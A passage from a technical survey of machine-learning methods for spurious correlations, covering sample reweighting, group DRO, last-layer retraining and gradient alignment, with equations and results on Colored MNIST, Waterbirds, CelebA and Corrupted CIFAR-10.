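Byrd and Lipton trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and trained nine networks per weighting for 1,000 epochs each. They then measured how many test images each network labelled as dogs. The data had no deliberate shortcut, so the experiment concerns only the weights.

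Early in training, the share of images classified as dogs depended strongly on the sample weights. The differences then shrank, and for most weightings the final networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. They also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, while networks that differed only in their random initialization agreed 78% of the time. Each weighting was represented by a majority vote over its nine networks, which tends to raise the first figure, but the sample weights still had little lasting influence.

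Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change the result. The classes then overlapped in principle, but the network could still fit all 10,000 images, and the result seems to depend on that.

The effect of the weights fades slowly, starting long after the networks have reached perfect training accuracy. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the models with extreme weights took more than 100 to settle, so someone who trains for the usual number of epochs may never see the effect fade.

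### Why the weights drop out

A short calculation for two classes shows where the effect goes. Let $m$ be the *margin* of a sample, the logit of its true class minus the logit of the other class. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ once the network fits the sample well. With a weight $w$, the loss becomes

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}.$$

A weight of 49 thus has the same effect as subtracting $\log 49$, or about 3.9, from the margin. This shift is large when typical margins are around 2. But after the network has fitted every sample, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all its logits. When margins reach 40 or 400, a difference of 3.9 hardly matters.

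Earlier theory establishes that, when a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear model approaches the *max-margin classifier* as training continues. This is the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. It depends only on where the points are, so any set of positive weights leads to the same boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of the effect for deep networks.

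Losing the weights does harm when the max-margin solution relies on the shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that it often does. An *overparameterized* model is larger than it needs to be to fit all of its training data. Such a model can combine a rule with memorised exceptions, and training favours the combination with the smallest parameters, which is roughly the one with the fewest exceptions. If the shortcut is wrong for 2% of samples and the intended feature is noisy and wrong for 16%, the model has less to memorise when it follows the shortcut.

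They proved a version of this for a linear model with one intended feature, one shortcut and many noise features that the model can use to memorise training examples. Under their conditions, the large model gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong, with or without weights, while a reweighted model without the noise features gets less than a quarter wrong.

### Larger models did worse on the worst group

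Sagawa and colleagues also trained reweighted models of increasing size on real images. For CelebA, they varied the width of a small residual network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they ran the images through a fixed, pretrained network and fitted a linear classifier using between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its features. The last row of the table comes from 3,000 artificial samples, 90% of them aligned. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

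| Dataset | Best small model | Models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |
| Artificial data | 71.5% | about 45% |

On CelebA, the best model was the narrowest one, which still misclassified 12.4% of its worst group during training. The large models classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most of those in the test set.

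Sagawa and colleagues tested the explanation directly on the artificial data. When they replaced the shortcut with noise, or when they made the groups equally large, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group. The problem got worse as the share of aligned samples rose and as the shortcut became less noisy relative to the intended feature.

### What the theory leaves open

The proof requires an aligned share of at least 99.95%, which is more extreme than any of the usual benchmarks. It also describes a limit that real training may never reach. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) measured how close a linear layer came to the max-margin classifier on standard datasets. The layer had not reached that classifier after ten times the usual number of steps, as expected if the distance shrinks only with the logarithm of the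 training time.

Some networks don't follow this pattern. Byrd and Lipton found that the sample weights still had an effect on a residual network after 1,000 epochs, and that the effect vanished when they removed *batch normalization*, a standard component that rescales the signals between layers. They could not explain why. The logits in these networks were large, which counts against the idea that batch normalization preserves the effect by keeping them small.

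The argument also depends on the loss function. Switching to squared error does not help, because a network that hits every target exactly has a loss of zero whatever the weights. A loss can keep its preference for minority samples if it multiplies the margin instead of the loss. *Thumb on the Scale* is one of the papers that discuss this option: *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which the *vector scaling loss* overcame the fading in overparameterized models. A simple two-class version is

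$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_g m}\right),$$

with a smaller factor $\Delta_g$ for minority groups. If $\Delta_g$ is 1 for aligned samples and 1/7 for conflicting ones, a conflicting sample needs seven times the margin to reach the same loss. Scaling up the logits preserves that ratio, whereas it swamps a fixed difference of 3.9.

In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, the amount that memorising a sample adds to the squared norm of the model's weights grows roughly with the square of the margin the sample needs. If conflicting samples needed seven times the margin of ordinary ones, memorising one would therefore add about as much as memorising 49 ordinary samples. Plain reweighting was supposed to achieve this same 49-to-1 ratio when 98% of samples follow the bias. This is a rough calculation, and a deep network may behave differently.

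### Stopping early and regularising

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the sample weights lose their effect. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) offer an explanation for the early benefit. They trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without sample weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but could not tell the two rare ones apart until step 183. With sample weights, it learned all of the distinctions by about step 70.

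Their theory replaces the network with a much simpler model, in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. If the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, learning to distinguish the rare ones takes about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size cancel this factor, so the model learns all distinctions at about the same time. The model converges to the same solution with or without weights. The analysis covers rare classes and squared error, so it applies to rare groups within a class only by analogy.

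With plain reweighting on shortcut data, unbiased accuracy also rises early in training and then declines. Stopping at the peak requires a way to detect it, such as a validation set with bias labels.

The alternative is to keep the network from fitting everything. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, stops the logits from growing without limit, so the 3.9 never becomes negligible. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training without discouraging large parameters, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the weights' effect faded and that an L2 penalty partly restored it.

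Byrd and Lipton have good reason to be uneasy about this remedy. The effect of a weight of 49 now depends on the strength of the penalty, and the importance-weighting formula doesn't specify how to set that strength. In practice, people try several strengths and compare worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. The weights then become another setting to tune rather than a correction that follows from the bias ratio.

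### Discarding majority samples

*Subsampling* also balances the data, by deleting samples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. In expectation, it targets the same balanced loss as reweighting, but it seems wasteful because it keeps only 4 × 56 = 224 of 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA.

Unlike reweighting, subsampling changes which points the network has to fit. In the memorisation argument, a model that follows the shortcut now has to memorise half of the remaining samples, so the shortcut loses its advantage. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on subsampled data, increasing model size improved worst-group accuracy instead of lowering it. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the best reweighted model, at about the same average accuracy. Byrd and Lipton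 saw the same contrast when they changed the class balance. Removing images of one animal made their networks predict the other more often, and reweighting the loss did not undo this.

The size of a balanced subset depends on the number of groups as well as the bias ratio. Colored MNIST at 98% has about 13 images in each conflicting group, so a balanced subset would contain some 1,300 images. At 99.5% it would contain about 300, or three for every pairing of digit and colour. A network can hardly learn to read digits from so few images, and deleting aligned images also discards most of the data's information about shape. The good results on Waterbirds and CelebA come from datasets with only four groups each, and at least the Waterbirds results relied on features from a pretrained network.

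### Group DRO

Group DRO sets the weights by the current loss of each group. It minimizes the largest group loss, which is the same as minimizing a weighted sum of group losses under the worst possible choice of weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss of group $g$. The algorithm alternates between two updates, which Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, describe as gradient descent on the network and exponential ascent on the weights:

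$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta_q L_{g'}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla_\theta L_g.$$

For example, suppose four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 2. With $\eta_q$ at 0.1, one step raises the last group's weight from 25% to 28%. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, its weight would reach 60%. Because each update multiplies the previous weight, a group whose loss has been high for a while keeps some of its extra weight after its loss falls. CVaR DRO, by contrast, drops a sample as soon as its loss is low.

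The weights now change during training, but this alone doesn't keep their effect from fading. When the network fits every training sample, all group losses are close to zero, every factor $e^{\eta_q L_g}$ is close to 1, and the weights stop changing. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with standard training under three regimes. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with standard training before the slash and group DRO after it.

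| Regime | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to convergence | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With the usual settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it gained 17 points even though both networks fitted all of the training images, so the course of training can have some effect on the final model. The largest gains needed both group DRO and strong regularization. Regularization without group DRO greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets, because the rarest samples are the first that a network fails to fit when it can't fit them all.

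The penalties had to be 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength. They didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

Even with heavy regularization, small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. It does not shrink during training, so a small group's weight can keep rising after its training loss has reached zero.

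### Retraining only the last layer

The methods so far all train the whole network on balanced or reweighted data. *Last-layer retraining* instead trains the network in the standard way and then freezes everything except the last layer, a linear function that turns internal features into logits. Finally, it trains a new last layer on data that the network has not seen.

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed *deep feature reweighting*, in which the new data contains equally many samples from each group. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen developed a similar method at the same time in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022). Their method trains the features on one part of the data without group labels, then applies group DRO to the last layer on another part that has them. In one Waterbirds experiment, the second part was 30% of the training data. Group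 DRO on the whole network became unstable in that experiment after about 100 epochs, and limiting it to the small last layer avoided this.

The unseen data is important because the network has memorised the minority samples it trained on. Its features for a training image of a waterbird on land may include whatever it used to memorise that image, and a new last layer could rely on this again. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted the features for Waterbirds, minority groups were more clearly separated from the majority in unseen images than in training images.

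Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a method from 2023, does not need group labels for the retraining data. It draws the held-out set from the same biased distribution and gives sample $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\kappa \hat{p}_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\kappa \hat{p}_j}},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct class, $\beta_y$ is one over the number of held-out samples in class $y$, and $\kappa$ is a setting. Suppose that the network gives an aligned sample a probability of 0.98 and a conflicting sample of the same class 0.01. With $\kappa$ at 4, the conflicting one gets about 48 times the weight. With $\kappa$ at 0, the formula only balances the classes.

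AFR also uses fixed weights, but their effect should last longer because a single linear layer can't fit a large held-out set perfectly and so has to trade some errors for others. *Thumb on the Scale* studies loss weighting for last-layer retraining in this same regime. Small datasets may be an exception. In Waterbirds, the held-out fifth of the training set is about 960 images, and the last layer of the usual network, ResNet-50, has 2,048 inputs, so it can probably fit them all. Even then, measurements by Hill and colleagues indicate that the effect would take a long time to fade.

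### Does the network already hold the intended features?

A new last layer can only recombine the network's existing features. If it recognises waterbirds on land much better than the old one did, the frozen part of the network must have encoded the bird as well as the background, and the old layer must have relied too heavily on the background. In that case, the shortcut comes mainly from how the network uses its features, and repairing it takes little compute.

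Hill and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that retraining on unseen data helps by itself. Some earlier results had suggested this, because worst-group accuracy rose even when the held-out set seemed as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues kept the total amount of data constant and varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training set and the held-out set. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced.

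They attribute the earlier results to hidden differences in how balanced the data was. On Waterbirds, for instance, researchers had taken the held-out data from the validation set, which is better balanced. AFR instead uses weights to balance its data.

For a given balance in the held-out set, retraining the last layer gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the entire network on data with that balance, with the closest match on CivilComments. This explains some of the success of last-layer retraining, but it also supports the idea that biased training produces the intended features, because without them the retrained models should have fallen well short. On CelebA, standard training with upweighted classes did very badly on the worst group, but retraining the last layer on class-balanced data still raised accuracy on that group to the level of the best class-balanced network.

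MultiNLI is a counterexample, because its classes are already balanced and standard training had a higher worst-group accuracy than every version of last-layer retraining in the comparison of class-balancing methods. In the experiment with controlled group sizes, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing earlier evidence that the best mix for MultiNLI contains more of the majority groups. Equal group sizes are a convention and do not always maximize worst-group accuracy.

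In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also avoid retraining the layers below the last one. They treat samples as the minority if their features lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their own. Within each class, they average the minority and majority centres so that the shortcut cancels out. They then learn a scale and a shift for each feature that move all samples of a class towards this average, and retrain the last layer. In their theoretical model, the best scale is 0 for a shortcut feature and 1 for an intended one. They report an average gain of about 20 points in worst-group accuracy over standard training, without using bias labels. The method requires a strong shortcut, since otherwise no sample lies closer to the wrong centre.

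De Moura Matos and colleagues intervene deeper in the network, switching off whole neurons or filters and leaving the remaining parameters unchanged. They use bias labels and a reweighted loss to decide what to remove. The pruned networks relied less on the shortcut and were competitive with other debiasing methods. This is weaker evidence about the original network than it seems, because choosing which neurons to keep is itself a way of fitting the data and may create a useful combination that the original network never used.

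A more serious complication is that the networks Hill and colleagues tested had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or on books and Wikipedia before they saw any biased data. They may already have been able to recognise birds, in which case last-layer retraining recovers what they learned in pretraining and is little evidence of what biased training teaches. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory is less encouraging for a network that starts from random weights. It predicts that when conflicting samples are very rare, the task feature barely grows while the shortcut comes to dominate, which would leave little of the task feature for a new last layer to use.

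## Gradient alignment

Fixed sample weights lose their effect as a network fits the bias-conflicting samples. Gradient alignment (GA) recalculates the weights at every training step from the network's current errors. It requires either true bias labels or a detector to identify the conflicting samples. Zhao and colleagues proposed GA in a 2021 preprint together with their detector, ECS, and published both at AAAI in 2023. An extended version from the same year adds self-supervised training tasks. The combination of ECS and GA is called ECS+GA.

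### From the loss to a sample weight

A training step follows the gradient of the loss, which is easy to calculate at the logits. For a sample with true label $y$, differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x)[k]} = \begin{cases} p(k \mid f(x)) - 1 & \text{if } k = y, \\ p(k \mid f(x)) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The step therefore pushes the correct logit up and all the others down. Zhao and colleagues define a sample's *gradient contribution* as the sum of the absolute values of these entries. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - p(y \mid f(x))$, so

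$$g = \big(1 - p(y \mid f(x))\big) + \sum_{k \neq y} p(k \mid f(x)) = 2 - 2p(y \mid f(x)).$$

An untrained network with ten classes gives the true label a probability of about 0.1, so the contribution is 1.8. At a probability of 0.99, the contribution is 0.02. The contribution never exceeds 2, whereas the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

At each step, GA adds up the contributions of the aligned and the conflicting samples in the batch and takes their ratio. The factor of 2 cancels, leaving

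$$r = \frac{\sum_{\text{conflicting}} \big(1 - p(y \mid f(x))\big)}{\gamma \sum_{\text{aligned}} \big(1 - p(y \mid f(x))\big)}.$$

The network then minimizes

$$r \sum_{\text{aligned}} \ell(f(x), y) \; + \sum_{\text{conflicting}} \ell(f(x), y)$$

on that batch. Multiplying the aligned losses by $r$ also multiplies their gradients by $r$, so the aligned total becomes the conflicting total divided by $\gamma$. The training code has to treat $r$ as a constant here, or the network could reduce its loss by changing the weight.

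When $\gamma$ is 1, the two totals are equal. Zhao and colleagues used this value for Biased Waterbirds and Biased CelebA, and 1.6 for Colored MNIST and both versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10. At 1.6, the conflicting samples supply about 62% of the combined total. They report that GA is not sensitive to values of $\gamma$ between 1 and 2. All classes share the same $r$, because a batch rarely contains conflicting samples from every class. The extra computation is negligible, since the network calculates the probabilities anyway.

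### One batch at three points in training

A batch of 256 images from Colored MNIST at a bias ratio of 98% contains about 5 conflicting images and 251 aligned ones. The table follows such a batch with $\gamma = 1$ and invented probabilities. The last column shows the ratio of the aligned images' total contribution to that of the conflicting images if each aligned image kept a weight of 0.02, as in plain reweighting.

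| Point in training | Aligned: $p$ | Conflicting: $p$ | Aligned: sum of $1-p$ | Conflicting: sum of $1-p$ | $r$ | Aligned total with fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 225.9 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 1.0 times |
| Aligned images mostly learned | 0.95 | 0.30 | 12.55 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.07 times |
| Conflicting images memorised | 0.95 | 0.99 | 12.55 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 5 times |

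GA starts out the same as plain reweighting, because every image has an error of the same size and only the numbers of images differ. Once the network gets most aligned images right, their errors shrink and GA raises their weight fourteenfold. With a fixed weight, the network would then learn almost entirely from five images. After the network has memorised those five, the aligned images would contribute five times as much as them under the fixed weight, so GA cuts the aligned images' weight to 0.004.

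Zhao and colleagues tracked the two totals on Colored MNIST. In standard training, aligned images dominated from the start. The gap narrowed later, but by then the network had learned to rely on colour. Under plain reweighting, the totals began close together, but the aligned images came to dominate as the network memorised the others. Unbiased accuracy rose and then fell accordingly, and adjusting $\gamma$ did not prevent the decline. GA kept the totals balanced throughout, and accuracy stayed high.

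### Why equal totals restrain the shortcut

The name "gradient alignment" is slightly misleading, because GA matches the summed sizes of the gradients at the network's outputs and ignores the directions in which they move its parameters. Fish, a 2021 method for training on data from several sources, does match directions. It favours parameters at which the gradients from different sources have a large inner product, meaning that they point the same way. In GA, aligned and conflicting samples pull in opposite directions on the shortcut, and a small calculation suggests that GA works because of this opposition.

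Take a two-class model with a single weight $u$ on the shortcut. This weight adds $u$ to the margin of every aligned sample and subtracts $u$ from the margin of every conflicting one. The derivative of the batch loss is

$$\frac{dL}{du} = -r \sum_{\text{aligned}} (1-p) \; + \sum_{\text{conflicting}} (1-p).$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the definition of $r$ makes this exactly zero at every step, so a shortcut weight that starts at zero stays there while other weights can still learn the task. With fixed sample weights, the two terms cancel at the start of training but stop cancelling once the errors on the two kinds of sample shrink at different rates. A deep network spreads the shortcut over many parameters and represents it more strongly in some images than in others, so the cancellation would only be approximate.

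It is also weaker with ten classes. Suppose that $u$ raises the logit of the digit paired with the image's colour. For a green zero, the opposing pull on $u$ is only the probability that the network gives to green's usual digit, because the network's errors on the other eight digits are unrelated to green. In an untrained network, that probability is 0.1, while the total error is 0.9. With $\gamma$ at 1, the aligned images therefore still pull the network towards colour nine times as strongly as the conflicting ones pull it away. This is much better than the factor of about 450 under standard training in the example batch, but the network will still learn something about colour.

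Setting $\gamma$ to 9 would cancel the initial pull, and the same value removes the remaining correlation in plain reweighting. With $\gamma$ at 1.6, $u$ stops growing when five-eighths of the probability that the model assigns to wrong digits on conflicting images falls on the digit paired with the image's colour. By this calculation, GA as tested limits the influence of colour on Colored MNIST but does not remove it.

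Balancing the total losses of the two kinds of sample would not produce the same cancellation. Ahn and colleagues also found loss a poor substitute for gradient size. They sample each image in proportion to its gradient size under a biased model, and when they used loss instead, accuracy on Colored MNIST at a ratio of 99.5% fell from 96.9% to 30.6%. They compute the gradients only once, so the result supports using gradient size as a signal but does not test GA.

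### GA against fixed weights

Zhao and colleagues reran the competing methods, using the same network and training schedule for every method on a given dataset. They trained more than 700 models. Training lasted 200 epochs on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, and 100 on Biased Waterbirds and Biased CelebA, where the networks started from pretrained weights. The table gives unbiased accuracy averaged over three runs, with the best epoch before the slash and the last epoch after it.

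| Dataset and bias ratio | Standard training | LfF | ECS with plain reweighting | ECS+GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 98% | 73.6% / 73.5% | 86.7% / 75.1% | 88.6% / 79.6% | 89.5% / 88.9% |
| Colored MNIST, 99% | 60.7% / 59.5% | 80.3% / 68.8% | 84.2% / 67.4% | 86.4% / 84.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (first), 98% | 30.4% / 27.7% | 50.4% / 49.4% | 47.5% / 42.6% | 51.7% / 50.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (first), 99% | 22.4% / 19.8% | 42.9% / 39.8% | 38.6% / 34.2% | 42.6% / 40.9% |
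| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (second), 98% | 27.2% / 25.3% | 49.0% / 47.3% | 53.2% / 48.8% | 57.0% / 55.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (second), 99% | 20.6% / 18.5% | 42.2% / 40.5% | 47.4% / 39.5% | 50.0% / 49.3% |
| Biased Waterbirds, 95% | 77.1% / 75.7% | 80.4% / 76.9% | 82.7% / 77.2% | 86.1% / 85.5% |
| Biased CelebA, 99% | 77.4% / 71.0% | 84.4% / 61.0% | 88.3% / 80.5% | 89.5% / 87.4% |

On the second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99%, ECS+GA scored 50.0% at its best epoch, compared with 20.6% for standard training. ECS with plain reweighting accounts for most of this gain, since it reached 47.4% without GA. By the last epoch, however, plain reweighting had dropped to 39.5%, while GA was still at 49.3%. The gap was larger on Colored MNIST at 99%, where plain reweighting lost almost 17 points after its peak and GA lost less than two.

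The same pattern holds for the other bias ratios. Across 13 combinations of dataset and ratio, GA with ECS beats plain reweighting with ECS by an average of 2.4 points at the best epoch and 7.7 at the last. GA therefore mainly helps by keeping accuracy that plain reweighting reaches and then loses. Detection errors do not explain that loss, because with true labels on Biased Waterbirds, plain reweighting still fell from 86.0% to 78.8%, while GA went from 87.9% to 87.7%.

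How much this matters depends on whether anyone can find the best epoch, which in these experiments required unbiased test accuracy. Zhao and colleagues reported results from the best epoch, as earlier papers did, but consider some of these results too optimistic. For example, on Biased CelebA, LfF beat standard training by 7 points at the best epoch but was 10 points worse at the last.

Papers handle this problem differently. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) uses the models from the final epoch. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) proposes choosing settings by the harmonic mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy on a biased validation set. A model that scores 100% on aligned samples and 10% on conflicting ones gets 18% on this measure, compared with 55% on an ordinary mean. This reduces the need for a balanced validation set, but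 it still requires bias labels to identify the conflicting validation samples.

Zhao and colleagues also measured *demographic parity*, which is 1 minus the difference in how often a model predicts a given class for the two values of the bias attribute. On Biased Waterbirds, ECS+GA scored 0.99 and standard training 0.57, so the background barely affected how often the ECS+GA network predicted "waterbird". On Biased CelebA, LfF scored higher than ECS+GA (0.80 against 0.73). The higher score is not necessarily better, because blond hair is more common among women in the test photographs and even a perfect classifier would score below 1. On *equality of odds*, which compares predictions within each true class, ECS+GA scored 0.91 and LfF 0.76.

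### Where other methods did better

ECS+GA's clearest loss was on the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99.5%, where it scored 35.0% and *product of experts* scored 42.7%. During training, product of experts multiplies the probabilities from a biased model and a new model, then rescales the products to add up to one. If the biased model gives the right label a high probability, the combined prediction is good, so the new model learns little from that sample. Zhao and colleagues used ECS to supply the biased model because the original versions were designed for language tasks.

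Product of experts also beat ECS+GA at 99% on the first version (45.6% against 42.6%) and at 99.5% on the second (42.4% against 41.8%). By the last epoch, it kept only its lead at 99.5% on the first version. LfF was ahead by 0.3 points at 99% on the first version, which is well within the variation between runs.

Product of experts is hard to recommend on this evidence, though. It reached only 64.4% accuracy on Colored MNIST at a 99% bias ratio, less than four points above standard training. On the second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 36.8% to 42.4% when the bias ratio increased from 99% to 99.5%, although the network then had half as many conflicting images. This gain probably came from something other than the conflicting images, but the experiments do not show what.

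### Very few conflicting samples

To test GA at higher bias ratios, Zhao and colleagues made versions of Colored MNIST with 180, 60 and 30 conflicting images. GA and plain reweighting both used the true labels.

| Conflicting images | Bias ratio | Standard training | Plain reweighting | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 99.7% | 32.8% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| 60 | 99.9% | 18.3% | 27.3% | 60.0% |
| 30 | 99.95% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 53.9% |

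A score of 53.9% is remarkable with only 30 conflicting images, about three per digit. The gap over plain reweighting is much wider than on the less biased versions, presumably because a network memorises 30 images very quickly and the fixed weights then stop helping. Three examples are far too few to learn a digit from scratch, so the network must have learned shape mostly from the aligned images. Even a few conflicting images can apparently keep it from relying mainly on colour while it does so.

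If a batch contains no conflicting image, the numerator of $r$ is zero, and so is the entire loss. For random batches of 256, this happens about 28% of the time at a ratio of 99.5% and 88% of the time at 99.95%. Unless the code handles such batches separately, the network gets a useful gradient from only about one batch in eight at the highest ratio. Including a few conflicting images in every batch would avoid the problem, but the network would see them more often and might memorise them sooner.

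### Starting with one kind of sample

Gradient alignment (GA) could in principle correct a network that has already learned the shortcut. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST at 98% by training on only one kind of image for 100 epochs and then using GA for another 100.

| First 100 epochs | Last 100 epochs | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Standard training | 73.6% |
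| Aligned images only | GA | 80.9% |
| Conflicting images only | GA | 87.5% |
| GA | GA | 89.1% |

Training that started with aligned images scored about eight points lower than training that used GA throughout. One explanation, from the analysis of how networks separate classes in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), is that the classifier's weights move towards the centres of the aligned features early in training, and the resulting reliance on the shortcut is hard to reverse.

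GA's formula may add to the difficulty. Suppose a network trained only on aligned images gives their correct labels a probability of 0.999 and gives those of the conflicting images a probability near 0. In the batch of 256, the sums of $1-p$ are then about 0.25 and 5, so with $\gamma$ at 1 each aligned image gets a weight of 20. GA would then give aligned images more influence than standard training does, even though the network already relies on colour. In the two-class calculation, the shortcut weight would stop growing but would not shrink. The $\gamma$ of 1.6 used on Colored MNIST favours the conflicting images, which may explain why the network recovered as far as it did.

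Training on conflicting images first was less harmful, even though there are only about 1,200 of them. The model has little chance to learn the colour rule from these images, because each colour appears with nine different digits.

### After the conflicting samples are memorised

GA controls only the ratio between the aligned and conflicting samples' contributions, so it can't supply information that the conflicting samples no longer provide. In the last row of the worked batch, the conflicting samples' values of $1-p$ sum to 0.05, and GA shrinks the aligned total to match. The combined total is 0.1, down from 9 before training. The aligned images can't pull the network back towards colour, but the network now learns little about digits from either group.

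With ordinary gradient descent, the network would barely change from this point on. Zhao and colleagues trained with Adam, which adjusts its step size to the recent size of the gradients, so their networks could keep changing. Either outcome is better than relying on the shortcut again, and both are consistent with the stable accuracy in late epochs.

The probabilities also don't show how a network classifies an image. It can give a green zero a probability of 0.99 because it recognises the shape or because it has memorised that image, and $r$ is the same in both cases. Stable accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the network has learned the task well. On the second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99.5%, GA with true labels reached 43.6% at its best epoch, compared with about 80% for networks trained on unbiased data. Better detection can't close that gap, because the true labels already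 identified exactly which 250 images were conflicting.

Gradient alignment can't be used if the training set contains no conflicting samples. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues point to methods like spectral decoupling, which penalizes large logits. But in their experiments, spectral decoupling never beat standard training by more than one point.

### Self-supervised tasks

The extended version of GA adds a *self-supervised* task to get more information from the plentiful aligned images. In this task, the network predicts something that the images themselves provide, without using class labels.

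For Corrupted CIFAR-10, the task is rotation prediction. The training code rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and an additional output predicts the rotation. Its loss is the average cross-entropy over the four versions. The task fits this dataset well because many of the corruptions, such as noise or a change in brightness, look the same in every orientation, so the network has to use the object in the image to predict the rotation.

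The same trick would be less promising for Waterbirds, where the position of the sky or the water also reveals the rotation. There, Zhao and colleagues used *dense contrastive learning*, which crops and flips each photograph in two different ways and divides the network's features into local patches. For a patch with features $q$, let $k_+$ be the features of the most similar patch in the other crop, and let $k_1, k_2, \ldots$ be stored patches from other photographs. The loss for that patch is

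$$-\log \frac{e^{q \cdot k_+}}{e^{q \cdot k_+} + \sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}}.$$

The loss is low if the matching patches have similar features and the others do not. Because the loss applies to every patch, the network has to represent the bird as well as the background. The table gives unbiased accuracy at the last epoch.

| Dataset and bias ratio | Standard training | With self-supervision | ECS+GA | With self-supervision |
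|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (first), 95% | 42.6% | 51.8% | 59.6% | 63.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (first), 99.5% | 15.6% | 23.7% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (second), 95% | 39.3% | 47.9% | 62.2% | 65.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (second), 99.5% | 14.2% | 20.2% | 40.5% | 48.6% |
| Biased Waterbirds, 95% | 75.7% | 80.8% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

Self-supervision helps ECS+GA most where conflicting images are scarcest. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99.5%, it raises accuracy by 10 points, taking ECS+GA past the best result for product of experts. This suggests that GA's accuracy there was low partly because it lacked varied examples to learn from. Self-supervision also helped standard training but left it far behind ECS+GA, so richer features alone did not stop the network from using the shortcut. Some of the gain may come from better image features, which would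 also help on data without a shortcut. The additional task requires more computation during training but does not slow down the finished model.

### Later ways of balancing training

A newer dynamic method avoids GA's dependence on conflicting samples. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, use pairs of inputs that differ only in the bias attribute, such as the same digit in two colours or a portrait and a version edited to change the person's gender. The pairs often amount to less than 3% of the training data. Each training step has two parts:

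1. A *corrective gradient* makes the network's internal evidence for each class more similar within a pair, while keeping pairs from different classes apart.
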